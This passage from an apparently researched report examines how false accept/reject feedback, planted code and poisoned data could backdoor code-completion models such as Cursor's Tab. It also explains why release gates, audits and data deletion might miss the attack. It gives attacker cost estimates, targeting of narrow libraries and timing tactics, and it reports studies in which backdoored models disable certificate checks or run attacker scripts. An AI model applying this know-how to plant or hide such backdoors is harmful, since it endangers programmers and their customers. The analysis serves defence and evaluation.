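In the test most relevant to code completion, the attacker asked for a program that fetches data from a web service and voted for answers that disabled the certificate check with `verify=False`. After training, the model chose the insecure program in 53% of two-option tests. When it wrote the program itself, 60% of its answers disabled the check.

This is the best evidence so far that votes alone can teach a model to write insecure code. For the open-ended figure, the researchers searched the answers directly for the insecure setting, so the result does not depend on how another model classifies flaws. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only general ability before release would not have noticed the attack.

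However, Hillel and colleagues do not state in their text how often the model disabled the check before the attack, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The model may also have learned to disable the check only for one cryptocurrency exchange. The sample training prompt and sample test request both name the same exchange, and the researchers report no separate result for other websites. Such a model would endanger that exchange's customers, but not every programmer who fetches a web page.

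The two code results also come from different training settings. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, because KTO could otherwise make the model collapse. The difference between 60% and 53% is therefore not evidence that insecure code is easier to obtain in open-ended answers than in two-option tests.

### Where votes had little effect

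The same attack was much weaker when the model had to state false facts in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. When they asked the model an open question about the invented animal or the financial news, it answered as it would have before the attack. It gave false answers only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and even then only 16% of the time.

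The 5,000 poisoned examples promoting false facts had less effect than the 200 promoting insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model contradict what it learned in training is harder than making it favor something it has already learned. Disabled certificate checks are common in public code, so the votes reinforced an existing pattern.

The multiple-choice results reveal little about completion. In a two-option test, the model only has to prefer a false statement it is shown, whereas a completion model has to produce the bad code from the user's context. The 60% success rate on open-ended code therefore matters more for a product like Tab than the higher rates on false headlines.

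The training method also made a large difference. Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with DPO, again poisoning 10% of 2,000 examples. They report a figure of 11% for false choices in the two-option test, compared with 51% and 65% under KTO. It is unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but either way the effect is less than a quarter of KTO's. On open questions, the model gave false answers 5% of the time.

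The attack's effects under DPO and KTO point in the same direction but are not comparable in size. Switching from KTO to DPO removed most of the effect in the multiple-choice test, even though Hillel and colleagues matched the other settings as closely as they could. They nevertheless call the effects comparable and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method. Tab uses neither method, so its vulnerability could be larger or smaller than either result suggests.

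### What neither study tested

Hillel and colleagues trained their model once on a fixed dataset. Sun and colleagues trained theirs repeatedly, but on code that programmers had written rather than on reactions to the model's own suggestions. Neither study had real users or a release gate, and neither reproduced the cycle in which a company releases a checkpoint, collects reactions to it and updates it again. The models had 350 million and seven billion parameters, and both were already old by late 2026 standards.

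No published experiment appears to have repeatedly retrained a language model on acceptances and rejections from hostile users. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) surveys attacks on training from human preferences and cites only one study of the online case, by Yang and colleagues, whose experiments used an 11-by-11 grid. Several newer studies test individual parts of the problem.

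Newer and larger models may also be vulnerable. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in modern open models running as coding agents, so that a trigger could lead to harmful actions on the user's machine. They fine-tuned the models on poisoned examples, then used a little reinforcement learning to restore their abilities. Their attacker had far more control than a user has, but the results show that the extensive training of recent models doesn't by itself prevent backdoors.

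Guo and colleagues poisoned a kind of reinforcement learning closer to Tab's, in which the model writes several new answers to each prompt and an automatic checker scores them. The attacker added about 200 prompts to a training set of roughly 10,000 programming problems and changed neither the model's answers nor the checker. With these prompts, the model was more likely to earn its reward by complying with a harmful request than by refusing it. After training, the attack success rate of a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 13.9% to 64.3% when the trigger was present, while its behaviour without the trigger hardly changed. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in on-policy training by choosing prompts, even if the model writes every answer and the attacker doesn't tamper with the scoring. However, the experiment had no honest users reacting to the bad behaviour, and the checker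 never penalised it.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had four participants, one of them hostile, each train a copy of a small model over repeated updates. The participants shared their answers to the same kinds of problems, an automatic checker scored them, and each copy learned from the combined set. The attacker supplied a quarter of the answers. In the coding test, the attacker submitted correct programs that also imported a software library the attacker could own. Within 100 updates, the honest participants' models imported it in more than half of their programs. An irrelevant phrase spread faster, appearing in nearly all of their answers to mathematics problems within about 40 updates.

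The attack worked because training gives a correct answer one score and applies it to every token, including those that contributed nothing. Tab also rewards an accepted suggestion as a whole. If a programmer accepts eight useful lines and one unnecessary import, the update makes all nine lines more probable. The coding test also used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which RLinf's developers had chosen to reproduce Tab's training. But the attacker wrote the malicious programs, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would produce them unaided.

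### A backdoor that passed a release test

The best evidence on release gates comes from *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of SkillOpt. SkillOpt leaves a model's weights unchanged and instead improves a file of written instructions that the model reads before each task. It runs the model on training tasks, compares the results with reference answers, and edits the instructions to correct the failures. It keeps a new version only if that version scores higher than the old one on separate validation tasks. The attacker contributes some of the training tasks, each with a trigger in the question and a false reference answer.

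On short factual questions, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The researchers poisoned 30% of the 400 training questions and left the 100 validation questions clean. The final instructions contained a rule that made the model give the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions with the trigger and to none of the 200 without it. In the one run with a direct comparison, the model answered 169 of 200 clean questions correctly, compared with 171 when it used instructions developed without poison.

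The validation test failed to stop the rule because none of its questions contained the trigger, so the rule had no effect on the score. A version containing the rule could then pass because of an unrelated improvement, which Koh and colleagues call the *carrier effect*. Cursor's gate for Composer seems easier to pass, since it requires only that a new checkpoint show no significant drop. A backdoor that did not affect the ordinary tests would not need an unrelated improvement to pass.

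In a smaller experiment with 100 training questions, ten of them poisoned, the same kind of gate kept the rule out. Versions of the instructions that contained the rule appeared repeatedly, but none beat the existing instructions on the clean validation questions. When 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation questions also carried the trigger and the false answer, the gate let the rule through. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the results show that an attacker gains a great deal by influencing the tests as well as the training.

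The attack failed on spreadsheets, where the model had to edit a workbook and the false reference answers required one extra entry in a particular cell. With a quarter of the 80 training tasks poisoned, the final instructions produced the entry in none of the 120 test workbooks that carried the trigger. The software that proposed the edits had access to the trigger and the entry, but it summarised them into general advice and lost the exact wording. When Koh and colleagues told it to keep exact wording, a limit on the number of edits still removed the rule linking the trigger to the entry in two of three runs. In the third, the rule remained and produced the entry in 32 of 40 workbooks.

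Training a model's weights involves no such summary, so the failure on spreadsheets is little evidence that products like Tab are safe. The carrier effect is more likely to apply to them, because it depends on what the gate tests and not on how the system stores what it has learned.

| Study | Who writes the bad output in training | Source of the training signal | Repeated training on the model's new outputs | Gate before each new version |
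|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Attacker | Corrected code | No | No |
| Hillel and colleagues | Model, at the attacker's prompting | Simulated votes | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Model, at the attacker's prompting | Automatic checker | Yes | No |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Attacker | Automatic checker | Yes, mixed with the attacker's outputs | No |
| Koh and colleagues | Attacker, as a reference answer | Comparison with reference answers | Yes, but only written instructions change | Yes |

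Even combined, these results do not show what would happen in a live product. As a bad suggestion becomes more common there, the attacker and honest users both react to it more often, so repeated training could help either side. Hillel and colleagues' experiment had no such feedback loop, because the attacker's votes were fixed in advance and nobody used the poisoned model before training ended. The clean batches in Sun and colleagues' experiment contained no reactions to the poisoned model's suggestions, so they do not measure honest users' rejections.

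The outcome probably depends on whether programmers notice the fault. An advertisement in a comment is easy to see, so honest users' rejections might remove it faster than the clean batches did. Honest users who overlook a disabled certificate check or an obsolete protocol could preserve the backdoor after the attacker stops.

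## Whether an attack would work on a product with many users

None of the published experiments included a large number of honest users reacting to the attacker's suggestion while the attacker was promoting it. A large product has many such users, which is the main reason to doubt that a few hostile accounts could change what its model suggests.

### How size protects a product

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report 400 million requests a day. If, for illustration, one in ten led to a displayed suggestion, users would react about 40 million times a day, and a person who reacted to 100 suggestions in a day would supply one in 400,000 of that day's reactions.

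With Tab's example reward, an attacker must supply about 21% of the feedback to promote a suggestion that honest users accept 5% of the time. To change Tab's suggestions everywhere, the attacker would have to add about 10.7 million false acceptances a day to the 40 million honest reactions, which would take 107,000 accounts sending 100 each. Few attackers could run that many accounts, and the company would almost certainly notice them.

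The large batches that Jackson and colleagues used to average out noise also reduce any one person's influence. A few false reactions would normally make little difference among so many sincere ones.

An attack also gets harder as it succeeds, because honest users see and reject the bad suggestion more often. If the attacker stops, these rejections start to reverse the change to the model in the next cycle.

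### Why the attacker needs only a narrow context

Most of those 40 million daily reactions concern other code, and the attacker can choose a context with few honest users. The attacker needs about 267 false acceptances if honest users react to the bad suggestion 1,000 times a day, and about 267,000 if they react a million times.

| Honest reactions to the bad suggestion per day | False acceptances needed per day | Accounts giving 100 each | Accounts giving 5 each |
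|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 267 | 3 | 54 |
| 25,000 | 6,667 | 67 | 1,334 |
| 1,000,000 | 266,667 | 2,667 | 53,334 |

These numbers and the threshold behind them are illustrative. The last column allows for an attacker who wants to look normal. An account that accepts the same insecure line 100 times a day is conspicuous, but one that accepts it five times in a day of ordinary work could go unnoticed. Limiting the feedback from each account would also force the attacker to use more accounts.

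A larger batch slows the attack but doesn't change whether honest or false feedback on this suggestion has the greater effect. The training software averages over the whole batch, so if the batch doubles because more people are writing unrelated code, both effects halve. The product's size also helps to hide the attack, since 267 extra acceptances would raise Tab's overall accept rate by less than 0.001 percentage points.

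Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for single organisations. These would have fewer honest users in every context, but an attacker would need an account inside the organisation, which is much harder to get than a public one.

### How feedback carries over between contexts

The table leaves out honest feedback on similar code elsewhere, which also affects the suggestion because the model has one set of weights. Suppose users of other libraries react to the same insecure line a million times a day, and 1% of the effect carries over. This has the same effect as 10,000 more honest reactions a day in the attacker's chosen context, so the attacker needs about 2,900 false acceptances a day instead of 267. If 10% carries over, the attacker needs about 27,000. The true fraction for Tab isn't public, and it probably varies widely between suggestions.

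Carry-over can also help the attacker, because honest users may accept the bad suggestion in other contexts. Programmers who test against a server on their own machine often have good reason to disable the certificate check, and their accepting suggestions to do so could make the model disable it more often in programs that handle customers' payments.

The attacker would therefore probably do best to target a library with a distinctive name and few users, because less of the feedback from honest users on other code would carry over to it.

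### How often developers accept insecure code

The calculations so far assume that honest users accept the bad suggestion 5% of the time, which is probably too low for a security flaw. Sun and colleagues cite research that found developers prone to accept malicious suggestions from manipulated code models, but give no rate. The coding sessions described earlier also suggest that many flaws would get through, but they don't show how often people press Tab to accept an insecure line.

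The accept rate for all suggestions gives a rough estimate of how often honest users would accept the insecure line, because programmers who don't notice the flaw should accept it about as often as a similar safe line. At the 18% accept rate of Snowflake's older model, the attacker needs about 93 false acceptances per 1,000 honest reactions. At the newer model's 26%, the insecure line passes the 25% threshold without false acceptances and has to compete only with the safe version. Extra honest users then provide little protection, because they accept the same code as the attacker.

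### The estimate of ten accounts

Sun and colleagues estimate that an attack would take much less effort, requiring around ten hostile accounts for a product with 100,000 users who share their data. They assume that the attacker needs a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the lowest rate they tested, and that a hostile account supplies as much feedback as an honest one.

At the 21% threshold, an attacker would need about 26,700 accounts on a product with 100,000 honest users, assuming every account, honest or hostile, reacts to the bad suggestion equally often. Ten accounts would be enough only if no more than 37 honest users encountered the suggestion.

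The two estimates differ so much because they apply to different kinds of feedback. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' paper could write the bad code into a correction, and few, if any, of the clean examples would have paired the same trigger with a different response.

Ten accounts would not cost much. Sun and colleagues put a GitHub Copilot subscription at about $100 a year, or $1,000 for ten, and point out that the attacker could sell the accounts afterwards. On a free product, they would cost almost nothing. At the Copilot price, the 2,667 accounts in the table would cost about $267,000.

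The estimate also assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a single account might be enough even on a much larger product.

### Why 250 documents can poison a large model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack on a model that learns from stored text depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

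With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the researchers saw no successful attack.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an existing eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

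Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that the clean text didn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it gave the model no evidence against the attacker's rule. The attacker supplied nearly all the examples that contained the trigger, however large the dataset became. This supports the argument about narrow contexts, since more users elsewhere would not protect a library that only a few people use.

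The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not apply to accepted suggestions. Souly and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and their documents contained the exact output the attacker wanted. If Tab makes the bad suggestion once in 1,000 requests, an attacker needs about 250,000 requests to accept it 250 times. If the attacker prepares files that make Tab give the suggestion half the time, this falls to about 500 requests.

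In a live product, honest users may also react to the bad suggestion in the same context. The number of false acceptances an attacker needs then rises with the number of honest reactions, as in the table.

Timing also matters. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. If Tab takes one step in each two-hour cycle, all the false feedback from that cycle goes into a single step, and a hundred steps take more than eight days. An attacker might therefore achieve more by spreading 250 acceptances over several weeks than by giving them all in one afternoon.

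The attacker would also have to keep poisoning the rewards, since further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in one of Souly and colleagues' other tests. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the study's main finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Teaching a model to insert a convincing security flaw at the right point in a program may take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish.

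The finding is more worrying for products that learn from corrected code, because they might train their models in a similar way to the fine-tuning experiments. One determined user could plausibly supply a few hundred corrections.

### Whether people attack feedback systems

The clearest evidence comes from spam filters. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly marked large numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked, but Gmail's size did not stop spammers from trying, and they had a reason to continue because they profit when their emails get through.

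People also attack ratings for reasons other than profit. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's mobile app. These reviews could affect the ranking without first changing a model's weights.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and other services in March 2016, and within a day users had made it post racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack. Tay is a famous example but a less useful one, because the episode doesn't show how much of its behaviour came from training on users' messages. CNN (2016) reports that Tay would repeat anything after the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements.

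Attackers could also target public rankings of AI models such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could recognise a chosen model from its wording with more than 95% accuracy, then vote for it whenever it appeared. In a simulation based on past votes, it took 322 false votes to raise a model from fifth place to fourth, and 3,127 to raise it to first. The attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, because the chosen model appeared in few of the random pairs. Someone attacking Tab would have the same difficulty with a suggestion that the model rarely makes.

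Researchers have since found strategies that need fewer votes. An attacker can change a model's rank by voting on two other models, much as feedback in one context can change suggestions in another. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that, in a simulation with about 1.7 million real votes, an attacker could improve a model's rank this way with only hundreds of new ones. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a smaller set of about 100,000 votes, false votes equal to less than 2% of the total could move many models up two or three places.

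An attacker can also vote honestly but choose which questions to ask. Fleisig and colleagues simulated an attacker who asked questions only in the language in which a model performed best relative to its rivals, and then voted for the better answer. Someone promoting a library on Tab could similarly work only on tasks that suit the library.

These rankings are easy to change because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. Similarly, when honest users like the safe and insecure suggestions equally, a small amount of false feedback decides the outcome. However, more honest users do make an attack harder when they vote on the same question. The ranking gives every vote equal weight, so an attacker should need roughly twice as many false votes when there are twice as many honest ones.

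All three studies used simulations, and Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt when the first study appeared in January 2025. The Gmail case is better evidence that people attack the feedback that trains a model, but that model filtered email rather than writing code. Outsiders would struggle to detect an attack on a coding assistant, because the false acceptances would appear only in the company's own records.

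### Other ways to make a model write bad code

Even if false feedback works, an attacker may prefer another method, such as putting bad code in a public project and waiting for a company to train on it. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) estimates that fake GitHub stars, which make a project look popular, cost about $2 each. Some collectors of training data may include a project once it has 600 stars, so an attacker could make a project eligible for about $1,200. Several well-known code datasets have no minimum number of stars.

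This method can also target a narrow group of users. Rubel and colleagues' trigger is text that already appears in the victims' files, such as a company's licence notice. They keep the insecure line out of the planted files, so software that scans those files for known flaws will miss it. Instead, the model learns a relationship between a word in the notice and a word in the code, and produces the insecure line only when a file contains the victims' version of the notice.

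An attacker could plant ordinary web pages instead of code. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. In the most effective attack, 0.1% of the web text contained the claim that file paths with a certain company's name should be handled with a particular command. That command downloaded and ran a script the attacker controlled.

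The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request that contained such a path. The largest agent, with four billion parameters, ran the command at least once for 92.7% of requests. The middle agent did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. The backdoor survived all the later training, including reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, and had almost no effect on requests without the trigger.

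The 92.7% figure overstates how reliable the attack would be on a single attempt. The attack also used 100 million tokens of poison, about as much text as several hundred novels. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training text, about 500,000 tokens. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show how much poison a commercial model with a much larger training set would need.

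An attacker who controls the training can achieve high success rates more directly. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that a tampered model produced one class of security flaw in 95% of cases when the surrounding code followed a certain formatting style. The backdoored agents of Syros and colleagues reached success rates of up to 96.2%. Both attackers, however, have to persuade people to use the tampered model, while someone giving false feedback can attack a product that already has many users.

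| Method | What the attacker must do | When the attacker can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts and rejects | Outweigh honest users on a suggestion the model already makes | After the next checkpoint, within hours on a cycle like Tab's |
| Corrected code | Get bad corrections past the company's filters | After the next update |
| Planted code or web pages | Get them into a training set | After the next major release, often months later |
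| Tampered model | Persuade people to use it | Before release |

Some attacks need no access to the model's training. An attacker can publish a look-alike package and wait for programmers to mistype the real name. An attacker who also wants a model to recommend the package would do better to plant code than to submit false acceptances, because planted code can contain a name the model has never produced.

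Planted code also seems better for spreading a common insecure habit, because it can affect several companies' models and the attacker doesn't need to outweigh the daily reactions of a large product's users. False acceptances are more attractive to an attacker who wants to quickly influence how one product completes code that few other people write, and they leave no public files for others to find.

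## What auditors cannot check when the model changes every few hours

Anyone trying to trace a bad suggestion to false feedback depends on the records the company kept, whether they are company security staff, customers or outside evaluators.

### From one bad line back to an account

Suppose a security team finds `verify=False` in a payment program in June, and the programmer remembers accepting it from Tab in March. To learn whether an attacker trained Tab to suggest it, the team must find out which checkpoint generated the line, which feedback was used to train that checkpoint, and which accounts supplied the feedback.

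The project's version history shows who saved the line and when, but usually not whether a model wrote it, although Cursor's *Privacy and data* lists audit logs and an interface for tracking AI-written code among its enterprise features. Asking the current model for the same completion proves little, because on the cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours that Jackson and Jain describe, Tab would be more than a thousand checkpoints past the one that suggested the line by June. Cursor could reliably identify that checkpoint only if it had stored a checkpoint number with each suggestion. The time alone might not be enough, because a company can serve an old and a new checkpoint at the same time during a release.

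The next step is harder, because every checkpoint inherits the effects of all earlier updates. If the suggestion's probability climbed from 2% to 50% over a hundred updates, no single batch of feedback caused the change. But if Cursor had kept the checkpoints, its staff could give each one the same context and see when the probability rose. If it rose once and stayed high, they could search 1,200 checkpoints with about 11 tests by repeatedly halving the range. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A model with ten billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, so a year of Tab's checkpoints would fill roughly 90 to 120 terabytes. (Tab's real size is not public.)

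Investigators could then estimate how much each reaction contributed. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, describe a method that suits this. For a small policy gradient update, reaction i changes the log-probability of the bad suggestion b in context c by approximately

η · R(sᵢ, aᵢ) · ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · ∇log π(b | c).

Here η is the size of the training step, and sᵢ, aᵢ and R are the context, suggestion and reward in that reaction. The product of the two gradients is large when both suggestions depend on the weights in the same way. An accepted `verify=False)` in similar code would score high, and a reaction to a suggestion about a web page's colours would score near zero. The calculation needs the user's code as the context, so a record that an account pressed Tab at 14:05 is not enough.

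Even a perfect ranking would not identify the attacker. In the earlier example with an 18% accept rate, 1,000 honest reactions include 180 acceptances and the attacker adds 93, so two thirds of the acceptances at the top of the list would come from innocent programmers. Investigators would need to compare the accounts' wider behaviour, which they could do only if each reaction were linked to an account.

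Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's five-hour cycle, but neither they nor Jackson and Jain explain how long Cursor keeps checkpoints or feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this audit trail exists.

### What privacy settings and deletion remove

Cursor's data terms depend mainly on a setting called Privacy Mode. The *Data Use & Privacy Overview* rules out training on customers' data when it is on. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train on them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found this wording in a version dated 3 September 2026 and last captured it on 21 October. The *Privacy Policy*, as it stood a week before the product became Grok Build, allows training on users' inputs and the model's suggestions if users explicitly agreed to it or reported the material to Cursor. Turning Privacy Mode off presumably counts as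 agreement. The policy also allows some use of material flagged for security review.

Privacy Mode can leave auditors without a record of the bad suggestion a victim received. It is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. In mid-June 2026, Cursor's *Security* reported that more than half of all users had it on, and that Cursor's servers handled these users' requests separately and kept their code out of the logs. A victim at a large company may therefore have the only surviving copy.

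Privacy Mode also affects whose feedback trains the model, because its users receive suggestions but their code cannot supply training data. If half of the honest users drop out of the training feedback, the attacker needs only half as many false acceptances. The effect is worse for a company's internal library. If everyone who uses the library works in Privacy Mode, the model receives no honest feedback on code that uses it, and only feedback on similar code elsewhere can counteract the attack. The attacker would have to know the library's name, but names can leak through job advertisements or published error messages.

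An attacker has to leave Privacy Mode off to influence training, so Cursor may store the attacker's data. But the attacker can then close the account, and Cursor promises in *Delete your account* to remove all associated data within 30 days. In mid-June, Cursor also explained on its *Security* page that it would not immediately retrain existing models after a deletion, though future models would not learn from the deleted data. By late June, Cursor had shortened the page and removed this explanation.

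A promise to keep deleted data out of future models makes sense when each model is trained from scratch on a stored dataset. With online training, checkpoint 43 may never be trained on the deleted reactions, but it starts from the weights of checkpoint 42, which was. An attacker could therefore delete the evidence of poisoning without removing its effect on the model.

Cursor's policy allows it to keep some data longer for safety, legal compliance and disputes, and makes exceptions to the right of deletion. Staff who suspected an attack in time could probably preserve the relevant records, but if somebody discovers the flaw a year later, those records may be gone. Cursor may also remove identifying details from data and use it for research, and it promises not to re-identify people. That protects honest users, but it would also prevent investigators from connecting a reaction to an account.

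GitHub faces a similar conflict with individual Copilot users. Opting out of training stops only future collection of their data. Where possible, GitHub removes identities or combines people's data during training. Users can ask GitHub to delete their data, and those in the UK and the European Economic Area can object to its legal basis for using it, a "legitimate interest" in developing AI. For Copilot's inline model, however, users' reactions influenced training mainly through revisions to the grader's instructions. These instructions are ordinary text, so staff can compare two versions without keeping every user's code.

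A company's response to a privacy scandal can also wipe out records all at once. In July 2026, a researcher found that SpaceX's earlier Grok Build tool, separate from Cursor, uploaded far more of customers' code than it needed. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the company promised to delete all user data already uploaded. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a later company statement that it had also turned off data retention by default. These were reasonable responses to the privacy problem, and there is no sign that anyone had poisoned the tool's training. If someone had, the deletion would have destroyed much of the evidence.

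The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep security records if they can justify the purpose and limit how long they keep them. It also exempts data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure. A company could store feedback under pseudonyms for, say, six months, and allow access only for investigations. But customers most want their code deleted, and that code is the most useful part of each record.

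### Why a release gate misses rare faults

If tracing a fault afterwards is difficult, a company might hope to catch it before release. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction r of contexts, and the company tests n contexts chosen at random. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 1 of 100,000 contexts, 10,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of finding it. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests. For any rare fault, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/r tests, where r is the fraction of contexts in which the fault appears.

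| Share of contexts with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

These figures assume that the model always makes the bad suggestion in an affected context and that the test always detects it. If the model makes it only half the time, the company needs twice as many tests. False alarms add to the work. In 300,000 tests, the bad suggestion would appear about three times on average, while a security scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of good suggestions would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

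Users would encounter the fault much sooner. If Tab displayed 40 million suggestions a day, as in the earlier illustration, a fault in 1 of every 100,000 would appear 400 times a day, or about 33 times in a two-hour cycle. Most users would have no reason to report an insecure line that worked.

Computing power is not the main obstacle to testing a completion model. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so running 300,000 tests in that time would add less than 1% to its load. Testing an agent takes far more computing resources, because each test can take many minutes and may need its own virtual machine.

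A deliberate trigger is even harder to find because the test contexts may not include it, as with Koh and colleagues' backdoor. If the trigger is the name of a public library, the company could test every name on a list. This would be a large but feasible search for Python, whose public index has more than half a million packages. If the trigger combines two names, there are more than 100 billion pairs to test. The name of an internal library would not be on the list.

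Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline when the gate compares each checkpoint only with the one before it. Suppose each Composer update lowered the rate of secure code by 0.1 percentage points, too little for the tests to detect. After a week of five-hour cycles, the rate would have fallen by more than 3 points, although every checkpoint had passed. The company can avoid this by also comparing new checkpoints with a fixed older version.

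### GitHub's slower releases

GitHub's inline model is an example of what a company can check when it has more time. As *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* explains, the Microsoft teams first trained the model to imitate 17,454 stored examples, 45% of which required no edit. They then used reinforcement learning on fixed collections of editing tasks, with 65,914 examples in the first phase and 179,931 after they added code completion and repeated some rare cases.

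The automatic grader rejected edits that were malformed or made working code fail to compile. Its language model scored the rest, and an edit needed at least 0.8 out of 1 to pass. GitHub could therefore regrade a response to a stored task without having to trace its reward to a user.

The teams tested checkpoints every 100 training steps on 19 cases based largely on earlier failures. They ran promising checkpoints on four larger benchmarks, then gave them to staff to use in the editor. Across both phases, 208 reinforcement learning runs produced 24 candidates for randomised experiments with Copilot users.

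These experiments lasted 5 to 14 days, and most ran for at least a week. The teams set *guardrail metrics*, measures that a candidate must not make significantly worse even if it improves something else. They measured the number of suggestions users accepted, dismissed and ignored, the number of characters users kept after 30 seconds and after five minutes, and the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two days. On a two-hour cycle, Tab would go through 60 checkpoints in five days and 168 in fourteen.

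The extra time helped most when people noticed faults that did not show up in the measurements. In the second round, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, but further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put new code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. The teams rejected them and later created the 19-case test to catch such failures. The final model still duplicates code in one of the 19 cases, a failure the teams reviewed and accepted in return for better completions. Nobody could review every Tab checkpoint this closely when the model changes every few hours.

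Longer experiments still leave a lot of uncertainty. In the experiment that led GitHub to adopt its first unified model, dismissed suggestions rose by 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. The increase was not statistically significant, so it did not count as a failure. A fault in 1 of 100,000 contexts would change the overall accept rate by no more than about 0.001 percentage points, far too little for such an experiment to detect. None of the guardrail metrics measures security. A slower release schedule would probably miss a rare backdoor too, but people could keep examining the same model after its release.

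### Outside tests of a moving model

Outsiders usually learn about a model's safety from a *system card*, a report in which the developer describes its tests of a named release. The practice builds on *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019), which proposed a standard summary that includes the model's date and version. A system card is useful only if the model people receive under the release's name is still the one the developer tested.

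Live training can make an evaluation out of date within hours. An evaluator who spent two weeks testing a model updated every five hours would encounter about 67 checkpoints and might not know which checkpoint produced each answer. If the evaluator found a serious flaw, the developer could reply that the flawed version was no longer in use, and the evaluator could not check that claim.

Neighbouring checkpoints can also behave differently. In the two training runs that produced GitHub's released models, scores on the 19-case test ranged from 14 to 19 and rose and fell between nearby checkpoints. The test is small, and GitHub never released most of those checkpoints, so Tab's versions may differ less. Still, a good result for one checkpoint is only weak evidence of how the next hundred will behave.

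Researchers have developed ways to detect changes that a provider does not announce. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. The drop in runnable programs shows that a test can correctly detect a change but give a misleading impression of its importance.

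In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a statistical test to compare two sets of outputs. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting various alterations to a model. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The method works well when there is a published reference, but Cursor has not released Tab's weights, so outsiders could only compare Tab with its own earlier behaviour.

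*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. The auditor requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the service reports for it, which can reveal even one step of fine-tuning. An editor normally shows a finished suggestion without its probabilities, so users of a product like Tab would have to rely on its visible output.

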